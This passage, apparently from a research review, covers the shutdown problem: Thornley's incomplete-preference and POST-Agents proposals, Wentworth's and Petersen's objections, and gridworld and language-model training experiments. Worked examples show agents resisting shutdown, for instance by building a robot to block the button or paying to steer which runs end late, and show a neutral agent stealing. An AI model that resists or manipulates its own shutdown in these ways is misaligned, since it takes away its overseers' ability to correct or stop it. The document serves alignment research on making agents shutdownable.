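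The repeated choice addresses a claim about the agent's preferences, but Wentworth's complaint was about a single run. Even if the agent might choose A+ in another run, it is still carrying out one plan in the current run, and its operators may not get another.

Petersen's other answer was that Thornley's proposal needs permissibility so that the agent does not mind shifting probability between runs that end at different times. If only one run were permissible, the agent would dislike losing probability from it and would have a reason to manipulate the button, but it has no such reason when several are permissible. Thornley's further conditions then determine what the agent does, and are meant to keep it from manipulating the button.

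### Two subagents and a missing precommitment

Wentworth next tried to model Thornley's agent as a committee of two subagents. One always prefers that someone presses the button, and cares about the quality of the outcome only if someone does. The other always prefers that nobody presses it, and cares about quality only if nobody does. Since each can veto a change, the committee has a preferential gap between every pressed outcome and every unpressed one.

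The members might agree to get the button pressed in cases where a pressed outcome would be especially good, and to keep it unpressed in cases where an unpressed outcome would be especially good. Committing to a plan at the start doesn't prevent this, because the members can make their deal first and then commit to a plan that manipulates the button.

Petersen had a technical quibble about the number of members. If there is one pressed run *p* and two unpressed runs *u*₁ and *u*₂, and the agent prefers *u*₁ to *u*₂, Bradley's representation theorem requires a member for every coherent completion of the agent's preferences. There are five, since *p* can rank above both unpressed runs, between them, below both, level with *u*₁, or level with *u*₂. Wentworth replied that two members are enough to determine the order.

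The more important reply was that the theorems do not involve subagents. A group that can be described as having incomplete preferences is different from a single agent that has them. But Petersen conceded that collusion looked like "the major initial hurdle" to building such an agent out of subagents.

Wentworth thought that if the members of a committee would trade with each other to imitate more complete preferences, a single agent with the same gaps should precommit to acting in the same way, though he said he had never worked through the mathematics. Petersen asked for an example of a precommitment that the agent itself, rather than the committee members, would strictly prefer to what it would otherwise do under DSM. The theorems imply that there isn't one, because no alternative plan predictably makes a DSM agent better off by its own preferences.

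The request is fair, but meeting it would not settle the dispute. A DSM agent compares whole plans, and a plan can already include everything a contract would have added. The agent may have no use for a precommitment because it already does what the committee would have agreed to do.

### What the agent will pay for

Wentworth then traced part of the confusion to two meanings of "preference". DSM takes a set of preferences as input, but the behaviour it produces might reveal different ones. Economists infer these *revealed preferences* from what an agent chooses or gives up. Wentworth wanted the gap to be in the revealed preferences. A shutdownable agent should never spend resources to switch between pressed and unpressed outcomes, in either direction, but should still spend them to get a better pressed outcome or a better unpressed one.

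*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* showed that no complete ranking fits this behaviour, for the same reason that no single set of utilities fitted the full pizza menu. Wentworth therefore needs a gap in the agent's preferences as much as Thornley does, and doubts only that the gap can last in a capable agent.

Petersen pointed out that choices usually leave preferences underdetermined. Someone who takes A when B is available may be indifferent between them or unable to compare them. Under uncertainty, a choice also depends on beliefs, so an observer cannot infer both beliefs and preferences from the choice alone. Wentworth agreed, but argued that the behaviour people want from a shutdownable agent is specific enough to imply a gap in its preferences, meaning a pair of options it cannot compare. His main question was whether a DSM agent can have such a gap without artificial limits on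 its abilities or environment.

Petersen had not yet formally described an agent that satisfies both DSM and Thornley's other conditions, so couldn't give a definite answer, but took the bounds on trammelling as grounds for optimism. However, those bounds concern which outcomes the rule allows, and Wentworth had asked which switches the agent would refuse to spend resources on. An agent can be allowed to choose either of two outcomes with a preferential gap between them and still spend resources switching from one to the other.

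### The forced first choice

Another commenter pressed this point with a decision tree, arguing that collusion does not require literal subagents, because a single agent can notice that its preferences split into parts and trade one part against another. For example, an agent might be able to avoid detection by letting itself be switched off, having arranged to be reactivated later in better conditions. It gives up a certain gain if it refuses to pass through the pressed state, and behaves just as a committee of negotiating subagents would if it accepts.

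Petersen asked for an example without the shutdown button, so the commenter returned to the single-sweetening pump. In that pump, an agent that foresees the whole tree must take B first, because otherwise it passes up A+.

Petersen replied that DSM permits the agent to end up with either A+ or B. Neither is mandatory, so the agent has no reason to shift probability from one to the other. The commenter answered that DSM does not permit the agent to end up with A, so its first choice is forced. The prospect of a later trade makes it reliably choose B over A, even though it has no preference between them.

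Both descriptions of the tree are correct, because Petersen is counting final outcomes and the commenter is counting actions. Two final outcomes remain permissible, but only one first action is. The agent takes B because it can then get A+, not because it prefers B to A.

Which of these matters for shutdown depends on what taking B involves. If pressing the button ends the agent's run for good, no trade can follow it and this tree never arises. But an agent might be able to arrange for someone to press the button and later call the arrangement off. Making that arrangement would be the kind of interference that the gap was supposed to prevent. Petersen's answer was that Thornley's proposal includes more requirements than DSM, so a tree governed by DSM alone doesn't show what Thornley's agent would do.

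In the thread's last comment, the commenter considered an agent that breaks ties by staying on the side of the gap where it began. If it began with the button unpressed, it would steer towards the best unpressed outcome it could foresee, and would stop people from pressing the button along the way. Petersen did not reply to this comment.

### Thornley accepts the completion and adds a condition

Thornley conceded more than Petersen had. In the comments under *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, he agreed that in money pumps, agents that keep to a plan act as if they had completed their preferences. In the single-souring pump, an observer can describe such an agent as indifferent between A and B and preferring both to A−. The observer can do the same for any single decision tree in which the agent avoids dominated options, by treating everything the agent might choose as equally good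 and everything else as worse.

Thornley didn't think this would make the agent resist shutdown, because of a principle he called Timestep Dominance. It requires the agent to prefer one lottery to another if the first *timestep-dominates* the second, meaning that its expected utility conditional on when the button is pressed is at least as high for every possible time and higher for some time. The probability of each shutdown time doesn't affect which lottery dominates, so postponing shutdown doesn't count in a lottery's favor.

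Thornley's example compares leaving the button alone with blocking it. The agent shuts down either at the second timestep or at the third:

| Action | Probability of late shutdown | Utility if early | Utility if late | Overall expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Block the button | 0.9 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

The last column, which is an addition to Thornley's example, shows that an ordinary expected utility maximiser would block the button. An agent that satisfies Timestep Dominance leaves the button alone, because doing so gets it one more unit no matter when shutdown comes. Thornley argued that trammelling can turn a gap into a preference but cannot reverse an existing preference. Trammelling could make blocking attractive only if the agent first gave some runs zero probability and later gave them a positive probability, which he did not expect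 competent agents to do. He added that this was new thinking and that he wasn't yet confident in it.

The argument relies on the hypothesis that whenever an agent could resist shutdown, it also has a non-resisting option that timestep-dominates resisting. Thornley reasoned that resistance uses time, energy or computation that the agent could put to better use, and he invited counterexamples. One commenter replied that seizing the button might use no resources, or only resources that matter after the first possible shutdown. The commenter also thought that Thornley's plan permits an agent not to trade across its gaps but doesn't forbid it from trading, and doubted that a trained gap would be exact enough to hold when a tiny sacrifice on one side could bring a huge gain on the other.

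Another objection was that the principle would stop an agent from making any investment that pays off later, because shutdown might come first. Thornley answered that in such cases neither lottery timestep-dominates the other, so the principle does not apply. He accepted that the agent would then need other principles to pursue its goals competently, which he was still looking for.

### The pizza pair's four policies

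In the comments on the same post, Petersen maintained that the agent's revealed preferences are immune to trammelling. Wentworth was still unsure, and suggested that one of them work through a case in which offers to move from A to B and from B to A+ arrive by chance and the agent can commit beforehand. Neither posted a worked example in that exchange, but the one-offer version of the pizza example from *Why Not Subagents?* has this form, with mushroom as A, anchovy as B, and pepperoni as A+.

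The starting pizza and the offer are again each decided by even odds. The pair always accept pepperoni for mushroom, which leaves two free choices: whether to swap mushroom for anchovy, and whether to swap anchovy for pepperoni. The pair therefore have four policies:

| Mushroom for anchovy? | Anchovy for pepperoni? | David | John | Matching ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 2.25 | 1.75 | None |
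| Yes | Yes | 2.5 | 2 | Pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom |
| Yes | No | 2.75 | 1.5 | Anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom |
| No | Yes | 2 | 2.25 | Pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy |

The veto policy, which the contract improved on, refuses both swaps. It is also the only policy that no complete ranking can explain. Such a ranking would put mushroom at least as high as anchovy and anchovy at least as high as pepperoni, and therefore mushroom at least as high as pepperoni, but the pair prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Each of the other three policies matches a different strict ranking with pepperoni above mushroom, in which anchovy comes first, second or last. None of the three is better for both men than either of the others.

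Maximising a weighted average of the pair's utilities gives the same three policies. The pair do best by accepting only pepperoni for anchovy if David's weight is less than a third, only anchovy for mushroom if it is more than two thirds, and both swaps if it is in between.

This supports Wentworth's description of what happens at time zero. Whichever undominated policy the pair adopt, someone who knew the whole policy, including its responses to offers that never came, could describe it with a complete ranking. The example also fits Petersen's theorems, since planning ahead excludes only the dominated policy and leaves three permissible. The gap between those three passes Petersen's test, because raising both men's utility from one of them by 0.1 leaves the other two permissible. The pair's preferences alone are not enough to predict which ranking their behaviour will match.

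The example qualifies Petersen's informal remark that an agent doesn't care whether it gets one permissible option, another, or an even chance of either. If the pair toss a coin between the last two policies in the table, David can expect 2.375 and John 1.875, but both would do better by accepting both swaps.

In the shutdown case, anchovy stands for the outcomes in which somebody presses the button. Refusing both swaps is then the only policy that doesn't influence whether the button is pressed, and DSM excludes it. Each policy that DSM permits causes the button to be pressed in some cases, prevents it from being pressed in some cases, or does both. Thornley's further conditions alone would have to stop the agent from influencing whether the button is pressed.

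Timestep Dominance does not always achieve this. Suppose mushroom and pepperoni are late shutdowns worth 1 and 2, anchovy is an early shutdown worth 1, and the agent chooses its policy before it knows what it will hold. If it refuses both swaps, it averages 1.5 when shutdown is late and 1 when it is early. If it instead pays 0.1 to swap anchovy for pepperoni whenever it can, its average rises to about 1.63 when shutdown is late and stays at 1 when it is early, so resisting shutdown timestep-dominates leaving the button alone. Resisting adds a better-than-average run to the late shutdowns, and the agent pays only in those runs. If its attempts sometimes failed, it would also pay in some early shutdowns, and neither policy would timestep-dominate the other.

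## 2024 to 2026: whether incompleteness changes what an agent does

Petersen's theorems did not answer one objection to agents with incomplete preferences. If anything such an agent does could also be done by an agent with complete preferences, a designer may as well build the complete agent, which needs no special rule to avoid being exploited.

The objection predates the theorems. In July 2023 a commenter told Thornley that an agent using the Caprice Rule picks one of the best available plans, at random if there are several, and then carries it out without further thought. The commenter called such an agent "behaviorally indistinguishable" from one with complete preferences. The proposed test was to watch a single sequence of the agent's actions, knowing what it believes about the world, and try to construct a utility function over outcomes that could have produced those actions.

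Thornley offered the counterexample of an agent that trades A for B, trades B back for A, and then turns down B+. The first two trades suggest that it thinks A and B are equally good, in which case it should have wanted B+. The commenter replied that an agent that ranks A at the top could do the same, since it ends up with A and nothing requires it to take the shortest route. This is right by the commenter's test, but almost any single run would pass that test, because a utility function can give the top score to whatever the agent ended up with.

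In October, a commenter raised an engineering objection, arguing that anyone who can build an agent that follows DSM can just as easily build one with complete preferences, and that the latter will be about as powerful. The commenter conceded that DSM looked promising for someone who needs an agent with an unnatural preference, such as total indifference to shutdown.

### Two choices in a row

Petersen responded to the objection in a 2024 exchange under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Suppose an agent reliably takes A+ over A but has no preference between B and either of them. Offered all three, it takes A+ or B. A complete ranking that ties A+ with B predicts the same choices. But if the agent is offered A+, B and B+, which it prefers to B, the complete ranking predicts B+ for certain, because B+ ranks above B and therefore above A+. The agent may still take A+.

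The commenter asked whether the agent faced these menus one after the other. If it did, and if it cared about the intermediate steps, those concerns could explain its behaviour without any gaps in its preferences. Petersen answered with a case in which both choices are part of one final outcome. The agent picks A or B+, then picks A+ or B, and keeps both items. One pair is at least as good as another if the items can be matched so that each item in the first pair is at least as good as its partner in the second.

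There are four possible pairs. The agent rejects (A, B), because each item in it is worse than an item in (B+, A+). Nothing rules out the other three. To reject (B+, B) in favour of (B+, A+), for example, the agent would have to prefer A+ to B, and it doesn't.

Suppose an observer models the agent as considering A and B+ equally good. Since the agent prefers B+ to B, the model implies that it also prefers A, and therefore A+, to B. The observer then ranks the pair (B+, A+) above (B+, B) and wrongly concludes that the agent will never choose (B+, B).

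Petersen considered only that completion. This table adds the others:

| Ranking of the items | Permissible pairs |
|---|---|
| Gaps left open | (A, A+), (B+, A+), (B+, B) |
| A above B+ | (A, A+) |
| A level with B+ | (A, A+), (B+, A+) |
| B+ above A, and A+ above B | (B+, A+) |
| A+ level with B | (B+, A+), (B+, B) |
| B above A+ | (B+, B) |

For each pair that the agent might choose, some complete ranking permits it, so the single-run test succeeds every time. But no single complete ranking permits all three pairs. A ranking that permits (A, A+) must put A at least as high as B+, and therefore A+ above B, which excludes (B+, B).

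### Predicting an agent and designing one

The commenter accepted this as a point about prediction but said that people also want incomplete preferences because agents with complete preferences sometimes behave dangerously, and designers want an agent that behaves differently. Petersen had granted that an observer can always rationalise a past decision in several ways. If one of those rationalisations always describes an agent with complete preferences, the commenter concluded, "then let's just build that complete agent."

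Thornley argues that incompleteness changes what an agent will give up to make some outcomes more likely. Suppose an agent won't give up anything to shift probability between A and B in either direction. If its preferences are complete, it must be indifferent between them, so it will give up something to shift probability from A to B+, which it prefers to B. Only an agent with a preferential gap between A and B can refuse in both cases. Operators want both refusals when A is a run that ends early and B and B+ are runs that end late.

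This answers the commenter's point about hindsight, because the ranking that explains one finished run may give the wrong behaviour in the next, and a designer has to build the agent before either run. It does not show that a capable agent with gaps in its preferences will refuse to pay. The pizza pair also had gaps, and every undominated policy open to them matched a complete ranking.

In May 2026 a writer on the forum LessWrong argued that complete preferences need not be dangerous. A utility function can score actions as well as states of the world, so a trading agent could get a point for copying a profit-seeking trader whenever the trader's choice is legal, and a point for doing nothing whenever it is not. That agent would maximise utility and stay within the law. The writer also borrowed the idea behind Thornley's and Petersen's rules, that an agent can avoid exploitation by refusing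 any action that would complete a bad sequence. On this view, the argument from exploitation establishes very little, and the important questions are which agents are easy to train and which ones people will want to use. The writer was unsure how anyone could check that a trained constraint would still hold as the agent became more capable.

### From random choice to neutrality

Thornley has since rebuilt his proposal so that it depends less on what the agent would choose in some other run. In September 2025 he presented it as the POST-Agents Proposal, short for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". A trajectory is the agent's whole run up to shutdown. He now defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose one and sometimes the other. For example, someone might choose randomly between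 pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. Anyone could observe over a few visits that this person has no preference between pistachio and either kind of mint.

Thornley's argument from random choice to shutdown begins with an agent that lacks a preference between any two trajectories of different lengths. With some further conditions, the agent also lacks a preference between any two lotteries unless they give positive probability to exactly the same lengths. Thornley then assumes that an agent that lacks a preference between outcomes will not give anything up to shift probability between them. The agent therefore never gives anything up to make one shutdown time more likely than another, a property he calls Neutrality. This is close to the Timestep Dominance of his earlier work. In unpublished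 work, Petersen has derived it differently, from POST and the principle that an agent prefers a lottery that is at least as good within every comparability class and better within one.

The assumption about paying fills a gap in the 2023 exchange, where Petersen's bounds covered what an agent may choose but Wentworth asked what it would spend. Thornley defends the assumption with the example of an ice cream shop that picks the customer's flavour by spinning a wheel. A customer with no preference among the flavours will not bribe the server to bias the wheel. He adds that training will teach agents not to pay in such cases, since an agent sent for coffee wastes its user's money if it bribes the barista to make the right cup more likely than an identical left one. The coffee example is less convincing for shutdown, because a user who does not care which cup arrives may still care a great deal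 how long an agent keeps working. Ordinary training could then reward bribes that affect how long it works.

Thornley's treatment of trammelling has also changed. A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* suspected that the Caprice Rule completes an agent's preferences one at a time, as the agent settles each choice. Thornley agreed that this could happen, but only after the agent had faced a wide enough range of choices, which might take a very long time. He now argues that a competent agent always gives every shutdown time some probability. If it gave a time zero probability, no evidence could ever change its mind, and it would bet everything against that time for no gain. Every real choice, including whether to resist shutdown, is therefore between lotteries with the same possible lengths, and Neutrality applies to it directly.

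Thornley relies on resolute choice to protect agents from money pumps, which could otherwise pressure them to complete their preferences. He now answers Gustafsson's objection by saying that an engineer needs to know only that an agent can make a plan and stick to it, not whether doing so is rational.

The remaining problem is that, as Thornley admitted in 2023, an agent may not mind having the gaps in its preferences filled. His later remarks on self-modification help a little. He expects an agent to find changing its own preferences difficult and burdensome, so an agent with nothing to gain will not do it. But if further training starts to fill the gaps, the agent still has no reason to object, so the developers would have to notice the change themselves.

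### Complete preferences after all

Thornley dropped the name "Incomplete Preferences Proposal" partly because, he says, his agents' preferences are complete in deployment. With a few more conditions, Neutrality becomes Neutrality+, under which the agent works out its expected utility for each possible shutdown time, adds the results without weighting them by how likely each time is, and chooses the lottery with the highest total. This rule ranks every pair of lotteries with the same possible shutdown times, and on Thornley's account those are the only choices a deployed agent faces. The gaps in the agent's preferences matter during training, when they lead it to learn to ignore the odds of shutdown.

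This gives the commenter of 2024 a good part of what they asked for, since the agent people would use does have a complete ranking of its options. But it is a strange ranking, as Thornley's example of an agent that earns money for its user shows. The last column is an addition:

| Action | Probability of late shutdown | Dollars if early | Dollars if late | Overall expected dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
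| Work | 0.99 | 1 | 101 | 100 |
| Steal | 0.01 | 2 | 102 | 3 |

The neutral agent steals, because stealing earns it a dollar more no matter when it is shut down. An ordinary maximiser of expected dollars would choose to work instead. Thornley accepts this as a drawback, but replies that the agent will at least let people shut it down and retrain it to care about the law.

Neutral agents also violate independence, another of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which says that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery should not reverse the agent's preference between them. Money pumps exist against such agents too. Thornley grants that these could give an agent a reason to change its preferences, even if he and Petersen are right that incompleteness does not.

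The violation has a practical consequence called managing the news. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether business is bad or good. If business is bad, the agent earns $2 in total and shuts down late. If business is good, the agent probably shuts down early with $2, but earns $5 if it shuts down late. A late shutdown with $2 has probability 0.5, and one with $5 has probability 0.1. The agent can raise the probability of a late shutdown with $5 to 0.4 by building a robot in advance to resist shutdown when business is good. It builds the robot because doing so raises its average earnings given late shutdown from $2.50 to $3.33 and leaves its average given early shutdown at $2.

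The loophole in Timestep Dominance that the pizza example exposed arises for the same reason, because moving good runs into the late shutdowns raises their average. Thornley proposes making such commitments expensive. In his example, the robot is no longer worth building if it costs $1, and on the same figures any price above about 42 cents would rule it out. He also expects agents to choose the cheapest method, which will usually be one that people can see.

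### Wentworth and Lorell's own two subagents

In January 2024 Wentworth and Lorell published a shutdown proposal that used the kind of committee they had argued against. One subagent has a goal for the case where someone presses the shutdown button, and the other has a goal for the case where nobody does. Each plans as if its own case were fixed regardless of what the system does, so neither has anything to gain from influencing the button. The two subagents negotiate over how the system acts.

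One commenter thought the combined system must violate independence. Another doubted this, and said that if the argument of *Why Not Subagents?* applies here, the two subagents should merge into some kind of expected utility maximiser. The probability it assigned to the button being pressed would then mostly reflect the subagents' bargaining power rather than any evidence.

That is close to Thornley's result. He says his neutral agents behave like expected utility maximisers who are certain they cannot affect when shutdown comes, and his designers choose how much weight each shutdown time gets. Both designs end with a complete ranking in which the agent cannot change the weight on shutdown.

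The two proposals differ in how they treat evidence. Thornley's agent calculates what to expect given that shutdown comes late, and late shutdown can be a sign that business was good. An agent that treated late shutdown as imposed from outside would expect $3.50 in the coin example with or without the robot, so it would not build it. The drawback of this second approach is that the subagents must act on assumptions that the world may plainly contradict. Commenters asked how the subagents could keep reasoning sensibly when that happens, and how to stop a capable system from overriding assumptions it can see are false. Thornley counts it as an advantage that his agents can hold accurate beliefs about shutdown without caring about the odds.

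### Training agents to choose at random

Only Thornley's side of the debate has training results. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025), Thornley, Roman and colleagues trained simple agents to collect coins in gridworlds, small maps of squares on which an agent moves one step at a time. Their reward, called DReST, is smaller when an agent repeats a trajectory length it has already chosen. The agent cannot see or remember its earlier choices, so it cannot alternate between lengths.

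A small calculation shows why this favours random choice. Suppose an agent plays two rounds and can make each one short or long. It earns 1 for the first round and 1 for the second, but the second earns only 0.5 if it is the same length as the first. Always choosing the same length earns 1.5 in total. Tossing a fair coin each time earns 1.75 on average, which is the most an agent without memory can get.

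The experimenters scored the agents on two measures, where P(*l*) is the probability that the agent's run has length *l*:

Neutrality = −Σ P(*l*) log₂ P(*l*)

Usefulness = Σ P(*l*) × (expected coins at length *l* ÷ the most coins an agent could expect at length *l*)

With two lengths, Neutrality ranges from 0 for an agent that always picks the same length to 1 for an agent that picks each half the time. The trained agents learned to score well on both measures. An indifferent agent can also choose at random, so the sign that an agent has a gap in its preferences is that it keeps choosing at random when one length offers more coins.

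Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, moved to deep reinforcement learning agents and to language models, including Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also tested whether models trained to choose at random would refuse to accept a loss in order to influence shutdown. This is the step in Thornley's argument that the coffee example left in doubt. Training had not included this kind of choice. They report that, in all four language models, the share of answers that influenced shutdown was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than in models given a conventional reward. In a follow-up test where influencing shutdown brought little expected gain, the reduction was 17 to 27 points.

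These results support the step but don't establish it, because Thornley's argument needs an agent that never gives anything up for a longer run, and the results show only a lower share of bad answers. A neutral agent would also refuse however large the gain, so the models' better results at low stakes may mean that they still gave some weight to a longer run.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to the whole approach because neutral agents achieve less than they could. He considers a gridworld in which pressing a button extends a run from two steps to five. If a short run allows one coin and a long one allows a hundred, an agent that always extends its run collects a hundred, while a fully neutral one averages 50.5. Both get a perfect score for Usefulness, since each does as well as possible given the length of its run. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone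 who reasons that they will be better off not paying their taxes whether or not they are jailed, ignoring that paying makes jail less likely.

Thornley had discussed a similar case and denied that his agent makes this mistake, because the neutral agent doesn't prefer a longer run the way the tax-dodger prefers to stay out of jail. That defends the agent's rationality but doesn't help the user who wanted the coins. In deployment, the agent would not choose randomly between long and short runs, and the loss would look more like the choice between working and stealing.

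Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely other agents are to resist. Thorstad argues that Thornley's case for expecting resistance leaves out the request to shut down, which is evidence that something may be about to go badly wrong, so an agent that cares about human preferences would have reason to comply. But Thornley intends his proposal for agents that turn out not to care about those preferences, after attempts to align them or make them averse to resisting shutdown have failed.
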